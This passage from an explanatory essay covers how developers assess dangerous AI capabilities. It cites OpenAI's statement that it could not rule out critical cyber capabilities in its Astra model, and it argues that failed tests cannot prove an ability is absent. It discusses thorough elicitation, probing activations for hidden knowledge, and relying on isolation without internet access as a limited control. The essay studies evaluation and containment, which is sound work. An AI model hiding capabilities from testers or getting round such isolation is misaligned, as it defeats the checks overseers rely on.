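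OpenAI acted partly on that more cautious basis with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model at this level could find unknown weaknesses in well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra*).

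At that point OpenAI had not classified Astra as critical, and it called its assessment preliminary. It still paused activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to every model, because no number of failures proves that an ability is absent. In practice, we can be confident that a model that cannot write a working program will not break into a protected network. OpenAI's statement was informative because the company based its doubt on how well Astra had performed, not just on the general limits of testing.

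### Decisions without an upper bound

A developer can still support a narrower claim, such as that a model rarely breaks into a certain kind of server in two days with specified tools. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that tests can assess some misuse risks if testers make enough effort. Testers can give the model the tools and expert help that a criminal might have, train it on similar tasks and allow many attempts. If the model still fails, poor preparation becomes a less plausible explanation. The effort has to be serious because a model's setup can greatly affect its results, as when Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness.

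Evidence from inside a model can help explain a failure. Suppose a model overlooks the security flaws in a set of programs, but researchers can use its activations to tell the flawed programs from the sound ones. The model then has some of the necessary information and might use it if given better instructions or training. If the researchers find nothing, that is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the model may represent it in a form that their method can't detect. Schut and colleagues, for example, searched only for concepts represented as weighted sums and acknowledged that they could have missed others.

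These methods can justify a limited decision, such as letting a model work on certain tasks without internet access. That decision doesn't require an upper bound on everything the model can do, as long as the model stays isolated. But the developer has to test again whenever the conditions change, because a claim about two-day attempts with one set of tools doesn't cover a month of work with better tools.
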